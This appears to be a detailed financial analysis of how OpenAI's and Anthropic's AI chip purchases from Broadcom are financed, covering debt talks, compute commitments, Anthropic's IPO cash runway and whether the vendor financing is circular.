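The owner's money is unlikely to explain the $20 billion difference, since it made up only about 2% of the June vehicle for Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources may have been describing a first instalment, or the companies may not have settled on a size. Early figures for these deals are also unreliable. *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the talks that led to Anthropic's October deal, which came to $63 billion.

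Neither Broadcom nor OpenAI appears to have announced a signed deal or dropped the plan since October. It is too early to read much into that. Anthropic's deal took a little over two months from the first reports to the announcement, and at the same pace OpenAI's would come in mid-December. But Anthropic's deal was much further along in early October. According to one report, banks were already inviting other lenders to join its senior part, and Blackstone had committed $9 billion to its junior part.

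### Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled the chip, called Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026. It is for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplies the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica supplies the boards and racks, according to OpenAI (2026).

OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training new models, so it still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic, by contrast, uses its TPUs both to train and run models.

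Tan, who is selling the chip, said Jalapeño was as fast and efficient as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Google's TPUs when running language models, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also invited an outside research firm, SemiAnalysis, to run its own benchmarks at OpenAI's labs, and *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) rated the chip above Blackwell. Lenders would also want to know how it compares with Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation, because racks delivered in 2027 and 2028 will compete with Rubin.

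In August, OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios. It was already well into developing a second generation and had begun planning a third. Each new generation would benefit OpenAI but reduce the resale value of the first.

### The supply agreement

In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a partnership to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. With 1.3 gigawatts under contract for 2027 and more than 5 expected in 2028, less than 3.7 gigawatts would remain for 2029 and the few systems due in 2026.

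The announcement did not explain how OpenAI would pay. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, said the companies had disclosed no financial details. OpenAI said the deal involved no investment or stock, and a spokesperson would not say how it would finance the chips, according to Fortune (2025).

How much of the 10 gigawatts the new money would cover depends on the price per gigawatt, and the available estimates vary widely.

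| Basis for the price | Price per gigawatt | $30 billion buys | $50 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cost of the first 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips | $13.8 billion | 2.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Highest reported cost of all 10 gigawatts | $18 billion | 1.7 GW | 2.8 GW |
| Low end of Tan's range for Broadcom's products | $20 billion | 1.5 GW | 2.5 GW |
| High end of Tan's range | $30 billion | 1.0 GW | 1.7 GW |
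| Fortune's 2025 figure for AI chips in general | $35 billion | 0.9 GW | 1.4 GW |

The first two prices are for chip production, while Tan's range may include other equipment that Broadcom sells. "Several gigawatts" for a little over $50 billion fits the lower prices better. At any price in the table, $50 billion would pay for all 1.3 gigawatts due in 2027, with some left over for 2028. At the middle of Tan's range, $30 billion would pay for 1.2 gigawatts, nearly all of the 2027 commitment. The two reports could therefore describe the same project with different end dates, though neither Scott nor 龙 suggested this.

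Neither sum would come close to paying for the whole agreement. Even at $18 billion per gigawatt, the 5 gigawatts that Broadcom expects to supply in 2028 would cost $90 billion.

### Earlier attempts to pay for the chips

OpenAI and Broadcom had not worked out how OpenAI would pay for their partnership when they announced it, The Information's *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* reported in May 2026. By then they were negotiating for Broadcom to finance the first phase of production. That phase covered 1.3 gigawatts and would cost about $18 billion, according to Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips Hits Snag*.

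Broadcom made it a condition that Microsoft buy about 40% of the chips. Microsoft would install them in its own data centres and rent them back to OpenAI, according to The Information's report, as excerpted in Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*. A person involved in the talks said a commitment from such a creditworthy company would make Broadcom confident of getting its money back.

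If the 40% applied to the cost, Microsoft would have paid about $7.2 billion. Broadcom would have received that money even if OpenAI later ran into financial trouble, and only the other $10.8 billion would have depended on OpenAI's ability to pay. Microsoft would also have become a second company with experience running the chips, which could have made used ones easier to find new users for.

OpenAI executive Sachin Katti called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. He expected it to be a drag in the long term but noted that it would apply only to the first chip. Microsoft had not agreed at that point.

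It is unclear whether Microsoft ever did. In June, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* said in its summary that Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips, but the body of the article said only that Broadcom had reportedly demanded this. In OpenAI's announcement, Tan named Microsoft as a partner for data centres that would use the chips, but Microsoft could provide buildings and power without buying the chips.

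The next attempt may have been the August package for Anthropic and unnamed others. CBINEWS, in *博通为AI芯片交易寻求高达1000亿美元债务融资* (2026), thought these might include OpenAI.

Some of the difficulty comes from the chip. If OpenAI stopped paying, the lenders would need another company to use the racks. Google already runs the same TPUs as Anthropic, but OpenAI is the only company known to be planning to use Jalapeño for its own models. OpenAI made the chip flexible enough to run language models from across the industry, which should help. Another company would still have to adapt its software to an unfamiliar chip, and might need OpenAI's cooperation while OpenAI was in default.

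The lenders can also choose other borrowers. SpaceX was seeking about $40 billion in October for Nvidia chips, which have many more potential buyers, and Oracle was in talks with Apollo and Goldman Sachs about a large chip purchase.

### How lenders would judge OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Annualized revenue is normally the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing". *OpenAI's $50B Revenue Plateau Sparks Selloff Across Nvidia* (Prior, 2026) linked the report to a fall in the shares of several of OpenAI's suppliers, including Broadcom.

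Two days after the Journal reported the financing talks, Brady (2026), in *The AI race may be decided by financing*, noted that OpenAI's revenue figure for the end of September was about $20 billion lower than the one circulating among investors a month before. Axios reported in October that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does with its own revenue. The lower figure therefore reflected a change of method and didn't mean that OpenAI had lost customers. Brady estimated that OpenAI's narrower method would reduce Anthropic's $60 billion at the end of July by about a third, to $40 billion.

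OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting the costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.

The plateau is also recent. OpenAI's revenue averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, but an annual rate of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. Two flat months after such fast growth might be a pause, but lenders who need five years of payments would want to know why growth stopped.

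No rent or repayment schedule for OpenAI's chips is public. If the terms matched those of Anthropic's June deal, with equal payments over five years, the burden would be as follows.

| Debt | Payment per quarter | Payment per year | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $1.75 billion | $7.0 billion | 14% |
| $50 billion | $2.9 billion | $11.7 billion | 23% |

OpenAI already spends more than twice its revenue, so for now the money for these payments would have to come from investors or other lenders, though OpenAI could easily make them if they were its only large cost. The chip lenders would be betting that OpenAI could keep raising money until its revenue caught up with its costs.

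The chips might help with that. OpenAI uses inference to serve its paying customers, and if Jalapeño uses less power for the same work, as OpenAI expects, each answer would cost less. Some of the payments would also replace rent for other companies' chips. However, OpenAI would save little if long contracts required it to keep paying for those chips too.

A higher interest rate would make little difference to the payments. At 12% on the whole $50 billion, the quarterly payment would be $3.4 billion instead of $2.9 billion, because most of the money goes toward the cost of the hardware. Lenders who doubted that OpenAI would last five years would want a guarantee, a lot of money from investors who take losses first, or a smaller loan, because a higher rate alone would not protect them.

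OpenAI is also still a private company. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had to cut a planned loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders could not reliably value the shares, The Decoder reported. Anthropic had the same disadvantage when it signed its note agreement in March, but its shares now have a market price.

### Who would guarantee the debt

Neither Scott nor 龙 mentioned a guarantor or reported any role for Microsoft in the October plan. Broadcom is the obvious candidate for guarantor because it protected the senior lenders in both of Anthropic's financing-vehicle deals.

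If Broadcom covered the same share of a $50 billion package as it did in those two deals, it would take on between $35 billion and $43 billion of OpenAI's risk. That would be a large change from the spring, when it refused to finance $18 billion of chips without Microsoft. A deal with no guarantee from Broadcom would be even more surprising, since outside lenders would be accepting a risk that OpenAI's chip partner had turned down.

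### OpenAI's talks beside Anthropic's deals

| | Anthropic's notes | Anthropic's October vehicle | OpenAI's talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Google, with Broadcom | Google, with Broadcom | OpenAI, with Broadcom |
| Borrower | Anthropic | A special-purpose vehicle | Not reported |
| Lender | Broadcom, or a partner it names | Banks, bond investors and Blackstone | Apollo and Blackstone, among others in talks |
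| Guarantor | None reported, but Anthropic has put up a cash deposit | Broadcom, for about $43.5 billion | None reported |
| Conversion into shares | Yes, into Anthropic shares | None announced | None reported |
| Evidence | A published contract, with redactions | A joint announcement by the lenders | Unnamed people who spoke to journalists |

The most important missing detail is who would borrow the money. Bloomberg's sources spoke of helping OpenAI "buy" chips, but headlines used the same word for Anthropic's lease. If OpenAI borrowed the money and bought the racks itself, it would, unlike Anthropic, bear the whole drop in their value. Scott described a separate company that would buy chips and lease them out, but only for Oracle's talks.

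There is much firmer evidence for the chips than for the loan. Both companies announced the 10 gigawatts, and Tan told analysts publicly that the 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 were under contract. If the loan talks fail, Broadcom will still be committed to deploying those chips, and OpenAI will need another way to pay for them.

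## Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic has enough money to pay for its computing through 2027 even if its revenue stops growing now. From late 2027 to the end of 2030, however, its existing contracts require it to pay an average of about $116 billion a year, which is more than its current annual revenue. Broadcom and the lenders financing the racks are therefore relying on Anthropic's revenue to grow.

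### Operating profit, net loss and cash flow

The October prospectus gave full results only through June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added third-quarter results. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | $14.4 billion |
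| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | $66.3 billion |
| First half | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $23.3 billion |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion loss | $104.0 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as computing and salaries. The net result also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. Cash flow, the money that enters and leaves the company's accounts, is different from both.

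Most of the $104 billion net loss took no cash from Anthropic. It included a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge came from revaluing convertible notes that Anthropic had issued to other investors. Existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company once the notes become shares, but that does not reduce the money available for rent. The operating loss accounts for only $1.3 billion of the other $10 billion, and AP did not break down the rest.

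Anthropic blamed the third-quarter operating loss mainly on two costs, Rijo reported. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which costs much more than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Anthropic would have avoided the loss if the short-term computing had cost 12% less.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second, excluding the donation charges and the cost of paying employees in shares, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In dollars, the profit rose slightly, to about $2.5 billion.

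By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, despite an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Payment in shares helps explain such a gap, because it is an expense that uses no cash. Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026) objected that Anthropic had never generated free cash flow on a cumulative basis. Both can be true, because Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in early 2026 but had used up about $10 billion of the money it had raised since its founding.

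On September 30, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion under a credit line, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's total commitments grew quickly during the autumn. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion in late October and thought Anthropic would need still more computing. The November 2 filing put it at $895.4 billion, and by November 10 it was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some of the increase since the first draft is because the later totals include payments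 as far ahead as 2045.

Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months to September 2027, and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves $377.7 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, at an average of about $30 billion a year.

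Four suppliers account for about 45% of the total. Each yearly average below is the contract's sum divided by its length in years. Actual payments will start lower and rise as capacity arrives.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average a year | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for leased TPUs | $125.2 billion | Five years | $25 billion | No exit reported |
| Google, for cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
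| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | If Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft commits such a breach, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| All others | About $494 billion | Up to 2045 | Varies | Varies |

The three cloud contracts set minimum spending. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

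Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX, another supplier, are much shorter. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is $37 billion a year, more than the average minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. But either side can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so Anthropic could be free of both by the end of May. This is the largest cost Anthropic is known to be able to drop quickly. If SpaceX ended the agreements, Anthropic would have to replace the capacity at short notice.

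Most of the other contracts are harder to cancel. Only $4.3 billion of the payments due by September 2027 come from the $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments, so about 94% of that year's bill is firm. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) separately counted $671.5 billion in contracts for Anthropic, classing $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

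Many of the conditions require suppliers to obtain financing, sites and regulatory approvals. Anthropic could not use these conditions to leave simply because it had fewer customers. However, a general slump in AI would make it harder for suppliers to borrow, and some might then fail to deliver. That would reduce what Anthropic owed at a time when it needed less capacity. If Anthropic alone were doing badly, its suppliers could probably still raise the money and would expect to be paid.

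The total also leaves out likely payments under agreements with no fixed value. Radar Digital reported $150 billion to $175 billion of these, most of it for Google TPU computing from 2028 to 2031.

### How much revenue the payments would take up

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. The table shows the ratio of each year's fixed payments to revenue if revenue stays at that level, grows 25% a year, or grows 50% a year.

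| 12 months to September | Fixed payments | No growth | 25% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $69.8 billion | 86% | 69% | 57% |
| 2028 | $116.2 billion | 143% | 92% | 64% |
| 2029 | $116.2 billion | 143% | 73% | 43% |
| 2030 | $116.2 billion | 143% | 59% | 28% |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Revenue in the first year is $81 billion plus that year's growth, so it is $101 billion on the middle path and $122 billion on the fastest.
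- Payments after September 2027 are the same every year. In practice they will probably rise, which would make 2028 easier than the table suggests and 2030 harder.
- Anthropic signs no new contracts and none of the existing ones fall away.
- The payments without a fixed value are left out.

Sean reported that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue. At that share, the company nearly broke even. To keep these costs at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027 and $200 billion in the year after.

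Only the fastest path comes near those amounts. Growth of 25% a year, which would be excellent for most large companies, would leave Anthropic with 8% of its revenue for everything except computing in the year to September 2028.

Still, the growth Anthropic needs is much slower than what it has achieved so far. Its third-quarter revenue was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If revenue grew about 18% a quarter from that level for two years, it would total $200 billion in the second year. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and the annualized figure for the end of October was already 19% above the third-quarter average.

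A year without revenue growth would cost Anthropic little at first but do more damage the year after. If revenue stayed at $81 billion until September 2027, Anthropic would have $11 billion left after fixed payments. Its other costs ran at about $18 billion a year in the third quarter, not counting share-based pay and the donation charges, so it would fall about $7 billion short. Over the following 12 months, it would have to raise revenue from $81 billion to $200 billion, an increase of almost 150%, to get computing costs back to 58% of revenue.

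All these ratios look somewhat better than they should, because Anthropic's revenue includes its cloud partners' share of sales, which Anthropic can't spend on computing.

### Whether demand will keep up

People who think Anthropic can afford its contracts point out that it signed many of them because it was short of capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* described how the company rushed to sign cloud deals after unexpected demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork. The $5.0 billion of short-term computing supports that account, since Anthropic would have had little reason to pay such high prices unless it expected that it would otherwise have to limit customers' use or turn some away.

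Some of the new contracts will also replace this expensive capacity rather than add to it. Nolan reported that Anthropic expects to switch to cheaper long-term computing as its own dedicated infrastructure comes into use. Revenue from new customers therefore doesn't have to cover all of the payments.

Lenders have already bet on Anthropic's growth once, and they were right about 2026. Epoch AI found that investors arranged much of the early debt for Anthropic's chips and buildings before its revenue rose sharply. Annualized revenue was less than $9 billion in November 2025 and is now about nine times as high. But the next bet is much larger, and another ninefold increase would take revenue above $700 billion a year.

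Existing customers have driven much of the growth. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year ago now spend, as a group, about nine times as much. A few very large accounts could produce this figure while most customers' spending grew far less, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) took it to describe the typical customer.

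One reason to doubt that Anthropic can pay is that its revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI because several of its models were unpopular and a competing model was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The October figure fits that forecast, but Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, pointed out a warning in the same filing that growth may slow sharply.

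Price competition has had a smaller effect so far. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so they explain little of the slowdown. They could matter much more if competitors kept cutting prices, because Anthropic might have to charge less while its contracts kept much of its computing costs fixed.

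Customers may also decide to spend less. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were pushing back against their AI bills, and that this could hurt Anthropic more than its competitors because it relies heavily on business customers. One person told Axios that some open-source models were just as good and cheaper. Any such pushback has not stopped Anthropic's revenue from growing a great deal since June.

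Anthropic's dependence on a few customers is harder to judge. PitchBook described Amazon and Google as its largest shareholders and largest sources of revenue, and warned that if either pulled back, Anthropic would be hurt in both respects. Rijo reported that Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over 12 months, and more than 1,900 that each brought in more than $1 million. That is a broad base, but the counts do not measure how much the largest few spend.

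The most serious weakness is that customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can cut its own. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text and other data that its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions, MarketWatch reported. A customer that prefers another company's model can cut its use within days. Anthropic typically arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026), and then pays for years. A weak model could therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue within a quarter without reducing that quarter's payments.

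### The IPO and the need for the notes

Anthropic's IPO closed on November 20. The company had set its price range during a sell-off in AI shares, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026), but it then priced the shares at $83, above the top of the range (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks earlier.

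Other reports gave much lower valuations for almost the same share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the valuation at $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range, compared with Nolan's $1.4 trillion. Nolan's figure is probably higher because it includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees and holders of convertible notes.

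Anthropic sold 1,103 million of the shares, and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million and kept the proceeds. Anthropic received $117.6 billion from the IPO and the private share sale. Added to the cash and short-term investments it held on September 30, that comes to about $249.5 billion.

This money changes how long Anthropic could survive without growth. The figures below show how Anthropic's money would run down if revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, fixed payments followed the schedule above, and other costs stayed at $18 billion a year. They exclude tax, fees and interest.

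| End of | With the IPO money | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | $242 billion | $125 billion |
| September 2028 | $189 billion | $71 billion |
| September 2029 | $136 billion | $18 billion |
| December 2030 | $69 billion | $49 billion short |

Without the IPO, Anthropic would have run out of money in early 2030. The $42 billion of notes would have covered most of the $49 billion shortfall, but only by postponing rent at 9% interest. With the IPO money, Anthropic could pay all its fixed commitments until the end of 2030 without issuing any notes, even if it didn't grow for four years.

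That result depends heavily on leaving out the extra TPU computing that Anthropic expects from Google, which would cost $125 billion to $150 billion. If Anthropic took that computing too, with the cost spread evenly over 2028 to 2031, it would owe about $94 billion to $113 billion more by the end of 2030. It would then be $25 billion to $44 billion short, and the notes would be useful again. If its revenue had stalled, Anthropic would presumably try to take less of that computing, but it is unclear how much freedom the agreement gives it to do so.

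Anthropic can also now sell more shares on the market. Its shares traded above $110 on December 1, up from about $82 a week earlier, EconoTimes reported. At $110, it could raise $42 billion by issuing about 382 million shares, roughly 2% of the share count implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation.

Anthropic's share price would probably fall if revenue stalled, but the company could still use the notes unless a default had limited their use. Because of the IPO, it would need them only after several bad years in a row, whereas in March it might have needed them after one.

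## Whether the financing is circular

The deals are circular in one respect, since Broadcom's guarantees help finance products it sells. But outside investors have supplied the cash for the racks, and payments from customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs. The argument that the financing is circular is therefore weaker for the chips Anthropic uses today than for the far larger quantity Broadcom plans to supply by 2028.

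### Vendor financing and circular financing

Vendor financing is credit that a seller gives or arranges so that a customer can buy its product. Car makers do this when they lend to car buyers. Financing is circular when money that a supplier provides or guarantees comes back to it as sales.

Vendor financing and circular financing often overlap, but either can occur alone. If a seller introduces its customer to a bank that lends at its own risk, that is vendor financing, but none of the seller's money comes back to it. If a chip supplier buys shares in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's chips, the financing is circular even though there is no loan.

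Suppose an AI company needs $100 of chips, which cost the supplier $60 to make.

1. **The AI company pays from its sales.** Its own customers have paid it $100, which it passes to the supplier. The supplier makes $40 and keeps it even if the AI company fails the next day.
2. **The supplier lends.** It hands over the chips in return for a promise of $100, so it has spent $60 and received nothing. If the AI company fails at once and the supplier takes back the chips and resells them for $30, the supplier loses $30.
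3. **An outside investor lends, and the supplier guarantees $85 of the loan.** The supplier receives $100 immediately. If the AI company fails and the chips sell for $30, the supplier pays the $55 still missing from the guaranteed $85. It loses $15 overall, and so does the investor.

In all three cases, the supplier may be able to record $100 of revenue if the sale meets the accounting rules. If the AI company eventually earns enough to repay the debt, that money comes from its customers in all three cases.

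Broadcom's notes work like the second case, and its financing vehicles work like the third. Broadcom guaranteed 85% of the money in June and 69% in October.

### Why suppliers lend where banks will not

Banks specialise in judging borrowers, so a chip supplier needs some advantage over them to lend sensibly. Economists have suggested several.

Seller financing can hide a discount. *Captive Finance and the Coase Conjecture* describes a theory by Brennan, Maksimovic and Zechner (1988) in which sellers use financing to charge rich and poor customers different prices. A seller that doesn't want to cut its price for everyone can offer cheap credit, which mainly attracts customers who are short of cash. If a buyer pays for $100 of equipment after a year at 4% interest, when a bank would have charged 12%, the $104 payment is worth $92.86 at the time of purchase. The buyer has received a discount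 of about 7%, though the list price has not changed.

Google and Anthropic resemble the rich and poor customers in this theory. Both use TPUs, but Google can pay from its own funds, while Anthropic has used outside credit. The notes contain no obvious discount, because their 9% rate is slightly above the 8.5% that unprotected lenders charged in June. Broadcom's guarantee may contain a discount. It saved the June vehicle at most about $2.3 billion of interest over five years, or 6% to 7% of what the racks cost. Unless Broadcom charges a fee for the guarantee, that saving is in effect a price cut, and Broadcom's sales figures slightly overstate its prices.

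A supplier may also learn about a customer's difficulties before a bank does. Smith (1987) argued that ordinary trade credit carries a high implied interest rate, which helps sellers identify customers likely to default. For example, a seller might offer a 2% discount for payment within 10 days and otherwise expect the full price within 30. A customer that gives up the discount to keep its money for another 20 days is borrowing at about 37% a year, before compounding, which few healthy companies would do.

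Anthropic's notes could provide a similar signal. If Anthropic had plenty of cash, it would normally lose money by issuing a note, so if it issued one, Broadcom would know that it had either found a very profitable use for the money or was running short. In Smith's theory, this information is most valuable to a seller that has made unrecoverable investments in a customer. Broadcom has to order wafers and memory long before its customers pay, so an early warning could save it a lot of money.

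A supplier can also press a customer to pay by threatening to stop deliveries, which may hurt the customer more than losing a bank's next loan. But the threat is most believable when the customer accounts for a small part of the supplier's sales. Anthropic should account for about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, according to trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026), so cutting it off would hurt Broadcom badly. Broadcom's better advantage is that it knows the market for used TPUs and already works with Google, the most obvious company to take them.

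*Captive Finance and the Coase Conjecture* adds an explanation specific to durable goods. Buyers of expensive equipment worry that its maker will later flood the market or cut prices, making their equipment worth less. A maker that lends against its own products shares that loss, so buyers have more reason to believe it will protect resale prices. Broadcom's guarantee gives the racks' lenders this kind of assurance. But Broadcom plans to ship Anthropic ten times as much capacity in 2028 as in 2026, using newer chips, and it stands to gain far more from those sales than from protecting the price of old racks.

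These theories show that a supplier can have good reasons to lend to a financially sound customer, but not that Anthropic is one or that Broadcom has priced the risk correctly.

### The critics' argument

In its October 1 story, Reuters called the relationship a prime example of the "reciprocal spending" that worries AI sceptics on Wall Street. The sceptics' case has four steps:

1. Broadcom funds its own customer.
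2. Some of Broadcom's sales would not happen without that funding.
3. Reported demand is therefore higher than customers could pay for themselves.
4. If the customer fails, supplier and customer lose money together.

A critic can be right about the first and last steps and wrong about the middle two.

### Whose money pays for the racks

The notes never pay out cash, so they cannot create the circle that Ehsan (2026) described in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion*, in which the supplier lends, the AI company spends the loan on computing, and the cash returns to the supplier as revenue. When Ehsan wrote in October, Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes until after its IPO.

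Investors and banks agreed to provide the $98.3 billion for the June and October vehicles. Broadcom could not easily have provided that money itself, since it ended its third fiscal quarter with $24 billion in cash, as Ehsan reported. Apollo and Blackstone offered parts of the June debt to other investors before the deal closed, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and those investors could have declined.

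Investors were mostly not relying on Anthropic, however, because Broadcom supports about $73.5 billion of the two packages, or 75%. When the October deal was announced, Hock Tan said it "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth", according to Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley. The best evidence for that is the $19.5 billion that Broadcom does not support. The other $43.5 billion mainly shows that investors trust Broadcom.

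The supported money could also pay for a large part of Broadcom's sales. Broadcom forecasts $115 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2027, and a third of that is about $38 billion. The October vehicle could pay for that third and have $25 billion left for later deliveries.

Broadcom's purchase of Anthropic shares in November is the most literally circular part of the relationship, because Anthropic could use the money to pay rent to Broadcom. But Broadcom and six other companies together invested $26 billion, less than a quarter of what Anthropic raised that month.

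### Sales that might not have happened

Supplier financing can create a purchase the customer would never have made, bring forward one it would have made later, or win one that would have gone to a competitor. Only the first adds permanently to the industry's sales, although the second can make growth look faster for a few years.

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, attributed Broadcom's loan to competition. He told Reuters that Nvidia was using a "massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". If he is right, Broadcom's credit partly determines whose chips Anthropic uses, and less of it adds to overall demand for chips. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, treated the June platform as an attempt to increase sales. Broadcom said the platform would let customers realise their plans "with speed and certainty",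 which suggests that it expected customers to make some purchases sooner.

Anthropic attributed its April agreement to "extraordinary demand" from customers. It had an incentive to say so because it was about to sell shares, but its heavy spending on short-term computing, which Broadcom's credit did not pay for, supports the claim.

Anthropic could also have paid for the October equipment without Broadcom's help. On September 30 it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, just over twice the vehicle's $63 billion. Buying the equipment outright would have left Anthropic with much less for its other commitments. That is a reason to prefer financing, but it does not mean the sale depended on financing. In March, however, Anthropic had less money, and Broadcom may have had to offer the notes to secure so large a lease.

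OpenAI's chip deal is better evidence for the critics, because Broadcom would not finance OpenAI's first chips unless Microsoft bought some of them. OpenAI wanted the chips, but neither its own credit nor the amount Broadcom would lend was enough to pay for all of them.

A shortage of chips weakens the critics' second step in another way. When a supplier can sell everything it makes, financing one customer mostly affects who gets the chips. If Anthropic had taken fewer TPUs, Google might have used some of them. This argument holds only while chips are scarce. Trend.at reported that about 80% of the $518 billion in Anthropic's earlier infrastructure plan was fixed by contract and payable whether or not Anthropic needed the capacity. Anthropic made these commitments because it expected computing to remain scarce. If the shortage ended, Anthropic would have to keep paying even for capacity it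 no longer needed, and those payments would then be poor evidence of demand.

### Demand and the ability to pay

The critics' third step depends on how much of Anthropic's spending its customers pay for. In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of about $8 billion, according to trend.at. Revenue covered about 37% of its operating costs, and investors had to cover the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue of $17.0 billion covered about 97% of operating costs.

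Broadcom's guarantees cannot have caused most of that growth in revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Anthropic's announcements of its annualized revenue, which rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion that September and $14 billion in February 2026. The note agreement took effect in March, and Broadcom's first backstop came in June.

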